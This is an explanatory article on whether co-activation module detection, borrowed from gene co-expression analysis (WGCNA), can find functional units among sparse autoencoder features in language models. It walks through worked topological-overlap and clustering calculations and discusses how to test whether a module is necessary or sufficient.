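# Can co-activation module detection find the functional units inside language models?

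## Dictionary features and the comparison with genes

Co-activation module detection sorts the internal components of a language model into groups. An analyst records which components are active at the same time over a large body of text, links those that often coincide, and divides the resulting network into modules, which are groups whose members have stronger links to one another than to the rest. Geneticists developed the procedure to find sets of genes that act together. Around 2024, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, began trying related methods on language models. They hope that modules will turn out to be functional units, groups of components that together do an identifiable job in the model's computation.

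Researchers obtain these components by running a second training process on the finished model, rather than by designing them. Many of the method's strengths and weaknesses follow from how that process works.

### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a long vector of numbers for each token and updates that vector layer by layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a layer as two steps. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer transforms each token's vector on its own. Each step adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The numbers at any of these points are the model's activations.

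A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

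Crowding causes interference, because activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours. This does little harm if features are rare, since two of them are seldom active on the same input. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so there is room for far more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a later textbook account, adds that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

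If superposition is roughly right, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and the task is to recover the list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with a single hidden layer that is wider than the vector it takes in. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large open release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the parts as follows:

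Encoder: $f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$

Decoder: $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$

Loss: $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$

$x$ is the activation vector and $f$ is a much longer list of strengths, one per feature. The function $\sigma$ sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its strength. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each non-zero strength, so training favours dictionaries that can rebuild most vectors from a handful of features. Variants differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Cunningham and colleagues penalised the sum of the strengths, and another design keeps only the *K* largest.

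The dictionary is the full set of learned directions, and each entry is a feature, meaning a direction together with its strength at each token. Cunningham and colleagues examined one feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the prediction of the letter "s" the most, as one would expect if the feature helps to complete "let's". The same dictionary had two more apostrophe features, for contexts like "they'll" and "don't".

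A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It is trained to predict an MLP sublayer's *output* from its input, so the first term of its loss becomes $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. A transcoder therefore describes a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes the contents of a vector. Their features are about equally readable. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

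A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 41 active features per token for one SAE on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE has about 16,000 features, so their average density is about 0.25%. Two features co-activate when they are active on the same token or, more loosely, within the same stretch of text. Li and colleagues used the looser definition and counted two features as co-occurring if both were active in the same block of 256 tokens.

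### Why a flat list is hard to use

Feature dictionaries are large. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 32,000 or 128,000 features for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. The Gemma Scope release contains more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), provides SAEs with 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. A person who spent one minute on each feature, eight hours a day, would need about 34 working days to review a single layer at the smallest of these sizes, and Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers.

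The list of features has no order, so reading it faster wouldn't solve the problem. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, report that many highly active features track punctuation, formatting or general turns of phrase, that related ideas are scattered across many entries, and that one sentence can activate thousands of features across the residual stream. Some of the scatter comes from the training method. A standard SAE gives each feature a single direction, and Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that this splits anything the model represents in two or more dimensions into several entries.

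Public databases attach a short description to each feature, which a language model generates from the texts that activate the feature most. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to use such descriptions and found them unreliable, which makes them a poor basis for sorting the list. None of the feature groups they extracted from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. Even an accurate description of a feature records when it is active, not what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes determining a feature's role from the model's weights instead.

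Grouping features by behaviour is appealing because an analyst can do it without trusting any label. If the three apostrophe features, or the forty entries related to Spain, are active together often enough, the analyst can find them and treat them as one object. Deng and colleagues also had a practical reason. Existing tools can trace how features in different layers contribute to a single output, but the resulting diagrams can contain hundreds of densely connected nodes, which someone has to group by hand to make the diagram legible.

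### Genes that rise and fall together

Geneticists faced a similar list two decades earlier. A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA, and the amount of that RNA is the gene's expression level. Microarrays, and later RNA sequencing, let researchers measure the expression of thousands of genes at once in each sample, which might be a tissue, a patient or a point in time. This produced a large table with genes as rows and samples as columns. The functions of most of the genes were unknown or only partly known.

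The way forward was to assume that genes whose expression rises and falls together across many samples probably share a job, a principle called guilt by association. *Plant genome and transcriptome annotations* gives the example of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins. A cell needs all the parts of a ribosome at once, so it regulates their genes together. The same review warns that the principle is not always reliable. *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks* (Wolfe, Kohane and Butte, 2005) used 8,341 microarrays to test how well co-expression identifies the known members of about 900 functional categories. The scores centred near 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Co-expression therefore carries real information about a very wide range of functions, but it produces many false positives when used to assign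 a job to one particular gene.

The standard tool for turning such a table into modules is weighted gene co-expression network analysis, or WGCNA, which correlates every pair of genes, strengthens the high correlations relative to the low ones, and clusters the result. Langfelder and Horvath (2008), in *WGCNA*, the paper that introduced the software package, remark that the approach can apply to many kinds of data besides gene expression. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on the rows being genes. Carrying it over to a language model needs four substitutions:

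| Gene co-expression | Language model |
|---|---|
| Gene | Feature |
| Sample (a tissue, a patient, a time point) | Token or document |
| Expression level | Activation |
| Pathway | Functional unit |

The number of features in a language model dictionary is broadly comparable to the number of genes in an expression study, but the language model data can include far more samples. In a study of breast cancer, *Similarities and Differences in Gene Expression Networks* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 genes and 1,212 tissue samples. Li and colleagues used about 16,000 features and up to 200,000 blocks of text, and more text is easy to obtain.

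The comparison with genes is loosest in the second row of the table. A biologist's samples are already separate, such as one per patient, but text has no natural unit, so the analyst must choose one. That choice affects which features can be grouped together. A feature for opening brackets and a feature for closing brackets will almost never be active on the same token, but they will often be active in the same sentence. Wide windows tend to group features by subject. With blocks of 256 tokens, the coarsest division that Li and colleagues found separated features for code and mathematics from features for English text. It is far from obvious whether features that share a subject also share a function.

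### Where the comparison is imperfect

Dictionary feature activations are mostly zero. Geneticists working with tissue samples can usually exclude genes with little activity, and Tran and colleagues did so because two genes that barely vary can correlate strongly without any biological reason. Doing the same with a dictionary would leave little to analyse, since nearly every feature is inactive on nearly all tokens. If two unrelated features are each active on 0.25% of tokens, they will both be active on about six tokens in a million by chance, but they will be in the same state, both on or both off, on 99.5% of tokens. A measure that counts shared inactivity as agreement would therefore link almost every feature to every other. The difference from gene data is one of degree, since single-cell measurements also contain many zeros. *A multi-stage soft computing framework for complex disease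 modelling and decision support* (2026) applied a variant of WGCNA to single-cell data from the lining of liver blood vessels and obtained nine modules. This shows that the procedure can run on sparse data, but it doesn't establish that the resulting modules are correct.

Features are also products of training, in a way that genes are not. Two laboratories that study a gene study the same stretch of DNA, but a dictionary depends on how many entries its makers allowed and how heavily they penalised activity. Even two training runs on the same layer can yield dictionaries that only partly match. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alone, Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs at seven widths, from about 16,000 features to about a million, so researchers choose the number of nodes in the network. Both Gemma Scope papers use "latent" instead of "feature" for what an SAE learns, to distinguish the learned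 entries from the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. The word "feature" is convenient, but it makes it easy to forget that a module of features might describe the dictionary better than it describes the model.

The remaining difference is that features are easier to switch off than genes. Switching off a gene takes laboratory work, and a living cell may adjust to the loss in ways that blur the result. Switching off a feature takes one line of code. The researcher sets its strength to zero while the model runs and compares the predictions with and without the change. Deng and colleagues did this for whole groups of features, using one graphics card to collect the activations. The operation is exact and repeatable, but to edit a feature they had to replace the model's own activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. A reconstruction always loses something, so the experiment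 is on a slightly altered copy of the model. Even so, the experiment is inexpensive, whereas geneticists often have to rely on correlation because theirs is too expensive. It therefore seems fair to require stronger proof for a module in a language model than for a module of genes.

Langfelder and Horvath supply much of that standard themselves. They write that a module may reflect a real pathway or noise, such as a technical artefact or contaminated tissue, and they recommend checking whether the clusters stay the same when the analysis is repeated. A cluster can pass that check without having any particular function. Tran and colleagues found several modules with an unusual share of genes from a single chromosome, and suggest that the genes' expression varied together because they were neighbours. Features that respond to different parts of a standard legal notice would be active together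 just as reliably, whether or not the model ever combines them.

A recognisable theme is not enough to show that a module is a functional unit either. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) grouped the SAE features of Geneformer, a model trained on single-cell gene expression instead of text, into 141 co-activation modules across 18 layers, with clear themes such as the cell cycle, immune signalling and metabolism. As the title indicates, the features revealed little about which genes regulate which.

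For language models, we need to test whether the method finds groups that reappear when we change the text, settings or dictionary, and whether removing one of these groups changes the model's output in the way its supposed function predicts.

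## What counts as a functional unit

An analyst must define "functional unit" before testing whether removing a module has the effect its supposed function predicts. Researchers use the word "functional" for quite different kinds of group. Li and colleagues, for example, call their clusters of features "functional lobes", although they define the clusters only by co-occurrence.

### Four kinds of group

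| Kind of group | What its members share | How an analyst finds it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger | The inputs that activate them | Co-activation over a body of text | Features active on the word "primary" |
| Related meaning | A subject or concept | Labels, or similar directions | Detectors for January, February and so on |
| Similar effect | The change they make to the output | Ablating or amplifying each feature | Features that make "hair" more likely |
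| Joint role | A behaviour that depends on the whole group | Ablating the group, and isolating it | Features a model needs to copy an earlier word |

A functional unit is a joint-role group. Co-activation finds same-trigger groups, so the method depends on how often the two coincide.

There is direct evidence that what activates a feature can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave features in Gemma 2 two scores. Both use the twenty tokens that rank highest when the model's output matrix converts a feature's decoder direction into next-token scores. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest triggers that are among those twenty tokens. The output score measures how far amplifying the feature promotes the best-placed of them. Across 100 random features per layer, high values of both rarely occurred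 together. Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and almost no output score. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if every word followed "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Selecting features by output score made steering, which means pushing a model's text towards a concept, two to three times more effective.

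*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* treats a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector determines what it then adds to the residual stream. A co-activation count depends only on the model's activations and the encoder, so it doesn't measure what a feature adds. The paper calls interpretation from activating texts "correlational rather than mechanistic", and the same criticism applies to modules built from those activations. The texts that activate a feature are still some evidence of what it does, because training links the two vectors, and in the Gemma 2 SAEs they point in similar directions.

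The paper's alternative needs no text. It multiplies the encoder vector by the model's input embeddings to see which tokens should activate the feature, and the decoder vector by the output matrix to see which tokens the feature should promote. It also multiplies the decoder vector by the weights of the next attention layer to see whether the feature affects which earlier tokens the model draws on. About a quarter of Gemma 2 features promote a coherent set of tokens, by cut-offs the researchers chose. Some others strongly affect attention, which a list of words would not show.

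The researchers checked these predictions by ablation. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they removed up to 100 coherent features per layer and, for each one, a similar-sized comparison feature active at the same position. Removing a coherent feature changed the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the feature's top predicted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For the comparison features, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. These tests used the text that activated each feature most strongly, so they are weaker evidence of its effect in ordinary text. The weight calculations also capture only direct routes to the output or the next layer, and a feature in the middle of a model may act through many later layers.

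### Necessity and sufficiency

A group of components is necessary for a behaviour if removing the group destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the analyst keeps the group and removes everything else in some stated part of the model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, turn these definitions into measurements. Let $p$ be the intact model's probabilities for the next token, $G$ the group, and $S$ the set of layers under study:

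Necessity: $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{without } G})$ is large.

Sufficiency: $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{only } G \text{ in } S})$ is small.

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Shilov and colleagues also check that the prediction breaks when they remove all the MLP neurons in $S$, except a few that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. Without this check, any group would look sufficient in layers that the prompt doesn't need. Sufficiency is always relative to $S$, because the rest of the model keeps working normally.

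Zero is the usual value of an SAE feature but may be unusual for a neuron, so a model could fail after ablation simply because its activations are strange. Activation patching avoids some of this problem by copying in activations from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying some activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run stops the model from answering "Rome", the activations they replaced were necessary to maintain that answer. If copying activations in the opposite direction makes the model answer "Rome" to the Louvre prompt, the copied activations were sufficient to restore it. Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so the comparison doesn't detect components that handle only the language or the request for a place.

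Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring back "Prize", because that activation already includes the head's contribution. But corrupting the head breaks the answer, so the head is necessary too.

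The results of corrupting or restoring components also depend on how the components combine. If an output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the output, but when both are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, but when both are corrupted, restoring either one repairs the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that corrupting components cannot identify all the parts of an OR arrangement, and restoring them cannot identify all the parts of an AND arrangement.

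Researchers also define sufficiency in different ways. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) requires that adding the group to a minimal network produce the behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) avoids tests that remove everything outside the group, because "everything outside" is hard to define for a single component. A claim that a module is sufficient therefore means little without knowing what else the researchers left running. It also means little for a very large module, since the whole model passes both tests. A useful result needs a fairly small group and a comparison with other groups of the same size.

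### From co-activation to function

Anyone who treats modules as functional units without running these tests assumes that features that fire together share a cause, that a shared cause indicates a shared function, and that a shared function makes the features a unit.

Features that coincide far more often than chance almost certainly have some common cause. An SAE computes all its features from the same activation vector, so a reliable coincidence reflects a regularity in those vectors. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction alone, with random directions as a control, and found that lobes and directions correspond. This is evidence that the regularity goes beyond co-activation. But the common cause may be trivial. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that raw co-activation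 mixes features that jointly represent one thing with features for concepts that merely tend to appear in the same texts. Features for the parts of a standard legal notice would coincide for that reason alone, and features that are active almost everywhere will coincide with nearly every other feature.

Inferring a shared job from a shared cause works reasonably well in biology because a cell that needs whole ribosomes benefits from controlling the ribosome's genes together. The nearest equivalent in a language model is that later layers can combine only the information available to them, so if a computation needs two features at the same token, both must be active there. This is a good reason to look for units among co-active features, but co-activation doesn't show that features form a unit, because the model may use them for entirely separate purposes.

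The SAE's training objective weakens the inference further. If two features always fired together in fixed proportion, a single feature pointing along their sum would reconstruct the activations equally well with half the sparsity penalty, so training should tend to merge them. Two features that often fire together but remain separate probably differ in some way, quite possibly in what they do.

Whether or not a shared job is enough to make a unit, there is good evidence that language models contain groups of neurons with specialised roles. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested groups of neurons associated with different domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Removing the neurons associated with the domain being tested lowered accuracy more than removing those associated with other domains. This held in every domain, whether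 the researchers set the neurons to zero, to their average values, or to their values on a contrasting input.

Components can serve the same function without depending on each other. Suppose ten features each suppress a different swear word. Removing nine would leave the tenth working exactly as before. All ten are necessary for the behaviour "avoids swearing", but a single feature is the whole unit for "avoids this particular word". An analyst therefore has to specify the behaviour before asking whether a group is a unit, and a co-activation network doesn't supply that specification.

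### Hard cases

Suppose two features are both active on the word "primary", but one raises the probability of "school" and the other raises the probability of "election". Grouping features by co-activation puts them in one module, while grouping them by their effects separates them. They might still have a joint role, for instance if the balance between them determines which word the model predicts. Their both being active on "primary" isn't evidence for or against a joint role, so testing for one would require removing each feature alone and then both together.

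The mismatch can be more extreme. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) studied SAEs in an artificial setting where the true features were known. In five pairs of features with opposite directions, it found features that the dictionary failed to detect but could still be used to steer. Ablating the relevant dictionary entry had exactly zero effect, but amplifying it had a strong and specific effect. A co-activation network would contain no useful information about such a feature, because the feature's entry isn't active when the feature is present.

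A detector for January and a detector for August have the same kind of function, but they are rarely active on the same token. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found such groups by clustering features with similar decoder directions, without using co-activation. In GPT-2, one cluster arranged the months in a circle, in calendar order. The researchers then tested two more capable models on questions like "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 125 of 144 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143. In early layers, moving the representation of the starting month to another point on a circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token. For weekdays, a circle taken directly from an SAE cluster in Mistral 7B worked nearly as well as one fitted for the purpose.

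The model evidently uses something that these detectors describe only as a group, and a search for features active on the same token could miss it. Bhalla and colleagues show that when a dictionary covers a continuous concept with detectors for separate regions, the activity of one detector makes the others *less* likely to be active. They propose linking detectors that are active together unusually rarely, as well as those that are active together unusually often. In real dictionaries, however, some detectors overlapped and others excluded each other. In a comparison using days, colours and temperatures, the probability that one feature is active given another separated the three concepts well, while similarity of decoder directions did not. This casts some doubt on the method of Engels and colleagues and suggests that co-activation can sometimes recover such groups, provided that the detectors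 overlap enough.

Even a correctly recovered group of month features may not do the arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary base-10 addition. It adds six and eight to get 14, using a general mechanism it applies across tasks, and then converts 14 into February. The circle represents the month, but the model does the addition elsewhere. An analyst who labelled the month features a "calendar arithmetic module" would identify the topic correctly but mistake the function. Engels and colleagues describe their definition of a multi-dimensional feature as purely statistical and not based on intervention.

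If either of two components can do a job, removing one changes nothing, so an analyst who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. For example, Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an", and the group still works when any one of them is removed. A functional unit must therefore be necessary as a group, but its members need not each be necessary.

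Co-activation can help here, since redundant components that are active together appear linked even when ablating them one at a time reveals nothing. It won't help with components that become active only when others fail, because they are idle on ordinary text and leave no co-activation to record. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads of this kind, which take over part of a task after a researcher disables the usual head. In one case, they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

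### Does a feature have one effect?

The discussion so far has assumed that what a feature does is a fixed property that features could share. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, which removes the same feature in many contexts and checks whether the output changes in the same way each time.

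They used Gemma 2 2B and three types of SAE on the residual stream after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. For each context in which a feature was active, they ran the rest of the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it, and subtracted the logits:

$\Delta^{(c)} = \text{logits}_{\text{feature removed}} - \text{logits}_{\text{feature kept}}$

Starting both runs from the reconstruction meant that its errors did not count as effects of the feature. The researchers then scaled every $\Delta^{(c)}$ to length 1, giving directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averaged the similarity of all pairs:

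$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$

$C$ is 1 if removal always pushes the output in the same direction. A low value is ambiguous, so the researchers also tested whether the effects lie along one line with opposite signs, fall into several clusters, or stay within a few dimensions. They used the label "diffuse" for effects spread over many dimensions.

They compared two kinds of features, using a distinction from programming. "Value-like" features carry stable information, such as the country a city is in, while "pointer-like" features support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. To find the pointer-like features, they used tasks such as copying a word from a random sequence, applying a made-up rule ("every storpist is a stopin") and translating words after a few examples. They kept features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of examples and that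 met a similar requirement across prompt templates. The counts below combine the three SAEs and exclude value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts. Some pointer-like features are counted more than once because they met the criteria on several tasks.

| Effect of removing the feature | Pointer-like (239) | Value-like (10,632) |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 (1%) | 25 (0.2%) |
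| Another structured pattern | 3 (1%) | 2,058 (19%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| No pattern met the criteria | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |

A single consistent effect is very rare in both populations. Value-like features more often have a structured effect, though it usually spans several directions. The many features in the bottom row failed every test, but this does not show that their effects are diffuse, and Hoang and colleagues do not extend their conclusions to them. The study also covered only one layer of one fairly small model, with at most 64 contexts per feature.

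The same study found that pointer-like features contribute to particular tasks, even though their effects are diffuse. The researchers ablated each task's whole set of selected features at the last token, adding the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that the model was otherwise unchanged. Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and SAE, and each time by more than the average for 20 random sets of the same size with similar activity. In a task where the model had to identify trigger words and output their label, ablating nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the random sets left it at 93.6% on average.

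These sets are same-trigger groups almost by construction. If two features are each active on at least 90% of examples, they must be active together on at least 80%. The result is therefore encouraging for co-activation, but Hoang and colleagues chose the task first and then looked for features active during it, whereas a module-detection algorithm has no task to start from. The ablations also tested only necessity, and they did not establish that each member of a set was needed.

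A feature that helps copy words should have diffuse effects on the logits, because it has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, even if its role stays the same. Grouping features by similar output effects would therefore split up a set of copying features, and an intervention test that required a fixed change in the logits would wrongly reject the set. For operations like copying, the test has to measure whether the model can still perform the task.

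## How gene co-expression analysis finds modules

An intervention needs a group of components to act on, and WGCNA produces candidate groups without anyone choosing a task first. Zhang and Horvath (2005) worked out its central steps in *A General Framework for Weighted Gene Co-Expression Network Analysis*, and Langfelder and Horvath later built the standard software around them. From the table of genes and samples, WGCNA produces a list of modules, a summary score for each module, and a measure of how closely each gene follows each summary.

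The arithmetic is the same for features as for genes, so the running example uses four features, A, B, C and D. A and B have a correlation of 0.9. C has a correlation of 0.8 with both, and D has a correlation of 0.3 with each of the other three.

### Building the network

WGCNA begins with the correlation between every pair of rows, $r_{ij} = \mathrm{cor}(x_i, x_j)$, which runs from −1 to 1. Correlation ignores scale, so a faint feature and a strong one can still score 1 if they rise and fall together. The next step converts each correlation into an adjacency, a connection strength between 0 and 1. There are two versions:

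Unsigned: $a_{ij} = |r_{ij}|^{\beta}$

Signed: $a_{ij} = \left(\frac{1 + r_{ij}}{2}\right)^{\beta}$

Two genes that always move in opposite directions have a strong connection in an unsigned network, which makes sense if one represses the other, but no connection in a signed network. *Analysis of Modular Hub Genes and Therapeutic Targets* (Barretto, Orda and colleagues, 2024) used a signed network on lung tumours so that each module would contain only genes that rise together.

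The exponent $\beta$ is the soft threshold. The older approach was a hard threshold, which links two genes if their correlation exceeds a cut-off and otherwise treats them as unconnected. With a cut-off of 0.85, A and B would have a link and A and C would have none, although 0.9 and 0.8 are not very different. Zhang and Horvath questioned whether a yes-or-no link is biologically meaningful. Raising the correlations to a power keeps every pair but widens the gaps between them. In an unsigned network with $\beta = 6$:

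$0.9^6 = 0.531 \qquad 0.8^6 = 0.262 \qquad 0.3^6 = 0.0007$

D's correlation with A is a third of B's, but its adjacency is only 1/729 of B's. Analysts usually choose the power with a rule about the overall shape of the network. Tran and colleagues chose powers of 5, 6 and 7 for three breast cancer datasets.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two rows can correlate by accident, but they are less likely to share a whole set of neighbours by accident. WGCNA therefore replaces each adjacency with a topological overlap. Ravasz, Somera and colleagues (2002), in *Hierarchical organization of modularity in metabolic networks*, defined this for networks in which a link is either present or absent. They counted the neighbours that two nodes share, added one if the nodes also had a direct link, and divided by the number of links of the less connected node. The weighted version, as *Netboost* (2019) writes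 it, is:

$$\mathrm{TOM}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{u \neq i,j} a_{iu}\,a_{uj} + a_{ij}}{\min(k_i, k_j) + 1 - a_{ij}}, \qquad k_i = \sum_{u \neq i} a_{iu}$$

The product $a_{iu}\,a_{uj}$ is large only when nodes $i$ and $j$ both have strong connections to the same third node $u$. The connectivity $k_i$ is the sum of all of node $i$'s adjacencies. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

For A and B, the calculation goes as follows. Each has a connectivity of 0.5314 + 0.2621 + 0.0007, or about 0.7943. Their shared connection through C contributes 0.2621 × 0.2621 = 0.0687, and the one through D contributes less than a millionth. So:

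$$\mathrm{TOM}_{AB} = \frac{0.0687 + 0.5314}{0.7943 + 1 - 0.5314} = \frac{0.600}{1.263} = 0.475$$

For A and C, the shared neighbour is B, which contributes 0.5314 × 0.2621 = 0.139. The less connected of the pair is C, with a connectivity of 0.525:

$$\mathrm{TOM}_{AC} = \frac{0.139 + 0.262}{0.525 + 1 - 0.262} = \frac{0.401}{1.263} = 0.318$$

| Pair | Correlation | Adjacency | Topological overlap | Distance (1 − overlap) |
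|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| A–C and B–C | 0.8 | 0.262 | 0.318 | 0.682 |
| A–D and B–D | 0.3 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 0.9987 |
| C–D | 0.3 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0.9989 |

C's overlap with A is higher than its adjacency to A because both connect strongly to B. Using overlap therefore brings A, B and C closer together and leaves D outside. Zhang and Horvath report theoretical and empirical evidence that the weighted version gives more cohesive modules than the unweighted one.

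Topological overlap protects against random noise, but not against a misleading common cause. For example, features for the parts of a standard legal notice would share nearly all their neighbours, so this step would make the module they form look even more convincing.

### Growing a tree and cutting it

WGCNA then clusters the nodes by the distance $1 - \mathrm{TOM}$. By default it uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with every node on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. A common way to measure the distance between two groups is average linkage, the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each:

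$$d(G, H) = \frac{1}{|G|\,|H|} \sum_{i \in G} \sum_{j \in H} \left(1 - \mathrm{TOM}_{ij}\right)$$

In the example, A and B join at a height of 0.525, C joins them at 0.682, and D joins last at 0.999. These joins form a tree, and cutting it at some height splits it into branches, which are the modules. Any cut between 0.682 and 0.999 gives A, B and C as a module and leaves D alone. A cut at 0.6 would also leave C out.

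With thousands of genes, cutting the whole tree at one height rarely works well, because a cut low enough to separate two tight modules may break up a loose one. Dynamic Tree Cut, the method that most WGCNA studies use, can cut branches at different heights based on their size and shape. Users still have to choose its settings, and Langfelder and Horvath call the best way to do this an open research question. *MODA* (2016) proposes picking the cut that makes the modules densest on average.

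Analysts also set a minimum module size. Hu, Dong and Guo (2025), in *The Transcriptome Analysis Provides New Insights into Signaling for Bamboo Shoot Development*, used 30 genes, and Tran and colleagues used 80 or 100. These sizes are sensible for genes, but any of them would exclude a module made up of only the six neurons that promote vowels after "an", which Shilov and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Applying WGCNA to a language model therefore requires reconsidering this setting.

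The software puts genes that fit no branch into a bin labelled grey, which is easy to mistake for a module. Barretto and colleagues list 48 modules, and the largest is grey, with 2,500 genes. The next largest has 1,023.

### Eigenfeatures and membership scores

A module of several hundred genes needs a summary. WGCNA uses the eigengene, which is the first principal component of the module's rows: the weighted sum that captures as much of their joint variation as a single series of numbers can. The equivalent for a language model is an eigenfeature. If the rows $x_i$ all have a mean of zero and the same variance, then

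$$E = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ maximise the variance of $E$, subject to $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$. For A, B and C, the weights are 0.585, 0.585 and 0.561, and the eigenfeature captures 89% of the variation in the three features.

A node's membership score is its correlation with the eigenfeature, $\mathrm{cor}(x_i, E)$. In the example, it is 0.96 for A and B, 0.92 for C and 0.32 for D. D's score is well above zero even though its adjacencies are almost zero, because the score is calculated from the original rows without the soft threshold. Membership scores help identify nodes near the edge of a module or between two modules. The nodes with the highest scores also tend to be the module's hubs, although a high score alone is not evidence of importance.

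If the cutting step divides the tree too finely, the software can use eigengenes to merge modules, joining those whose eigengenes are highly correlated. Hu and colleagues merged modules whose eigengenes had a correlation above 0.75. The right cut-off is not obvious, and Langfelder and Horvath say it is difficult in practice to tell whether related modules are truly distinct.

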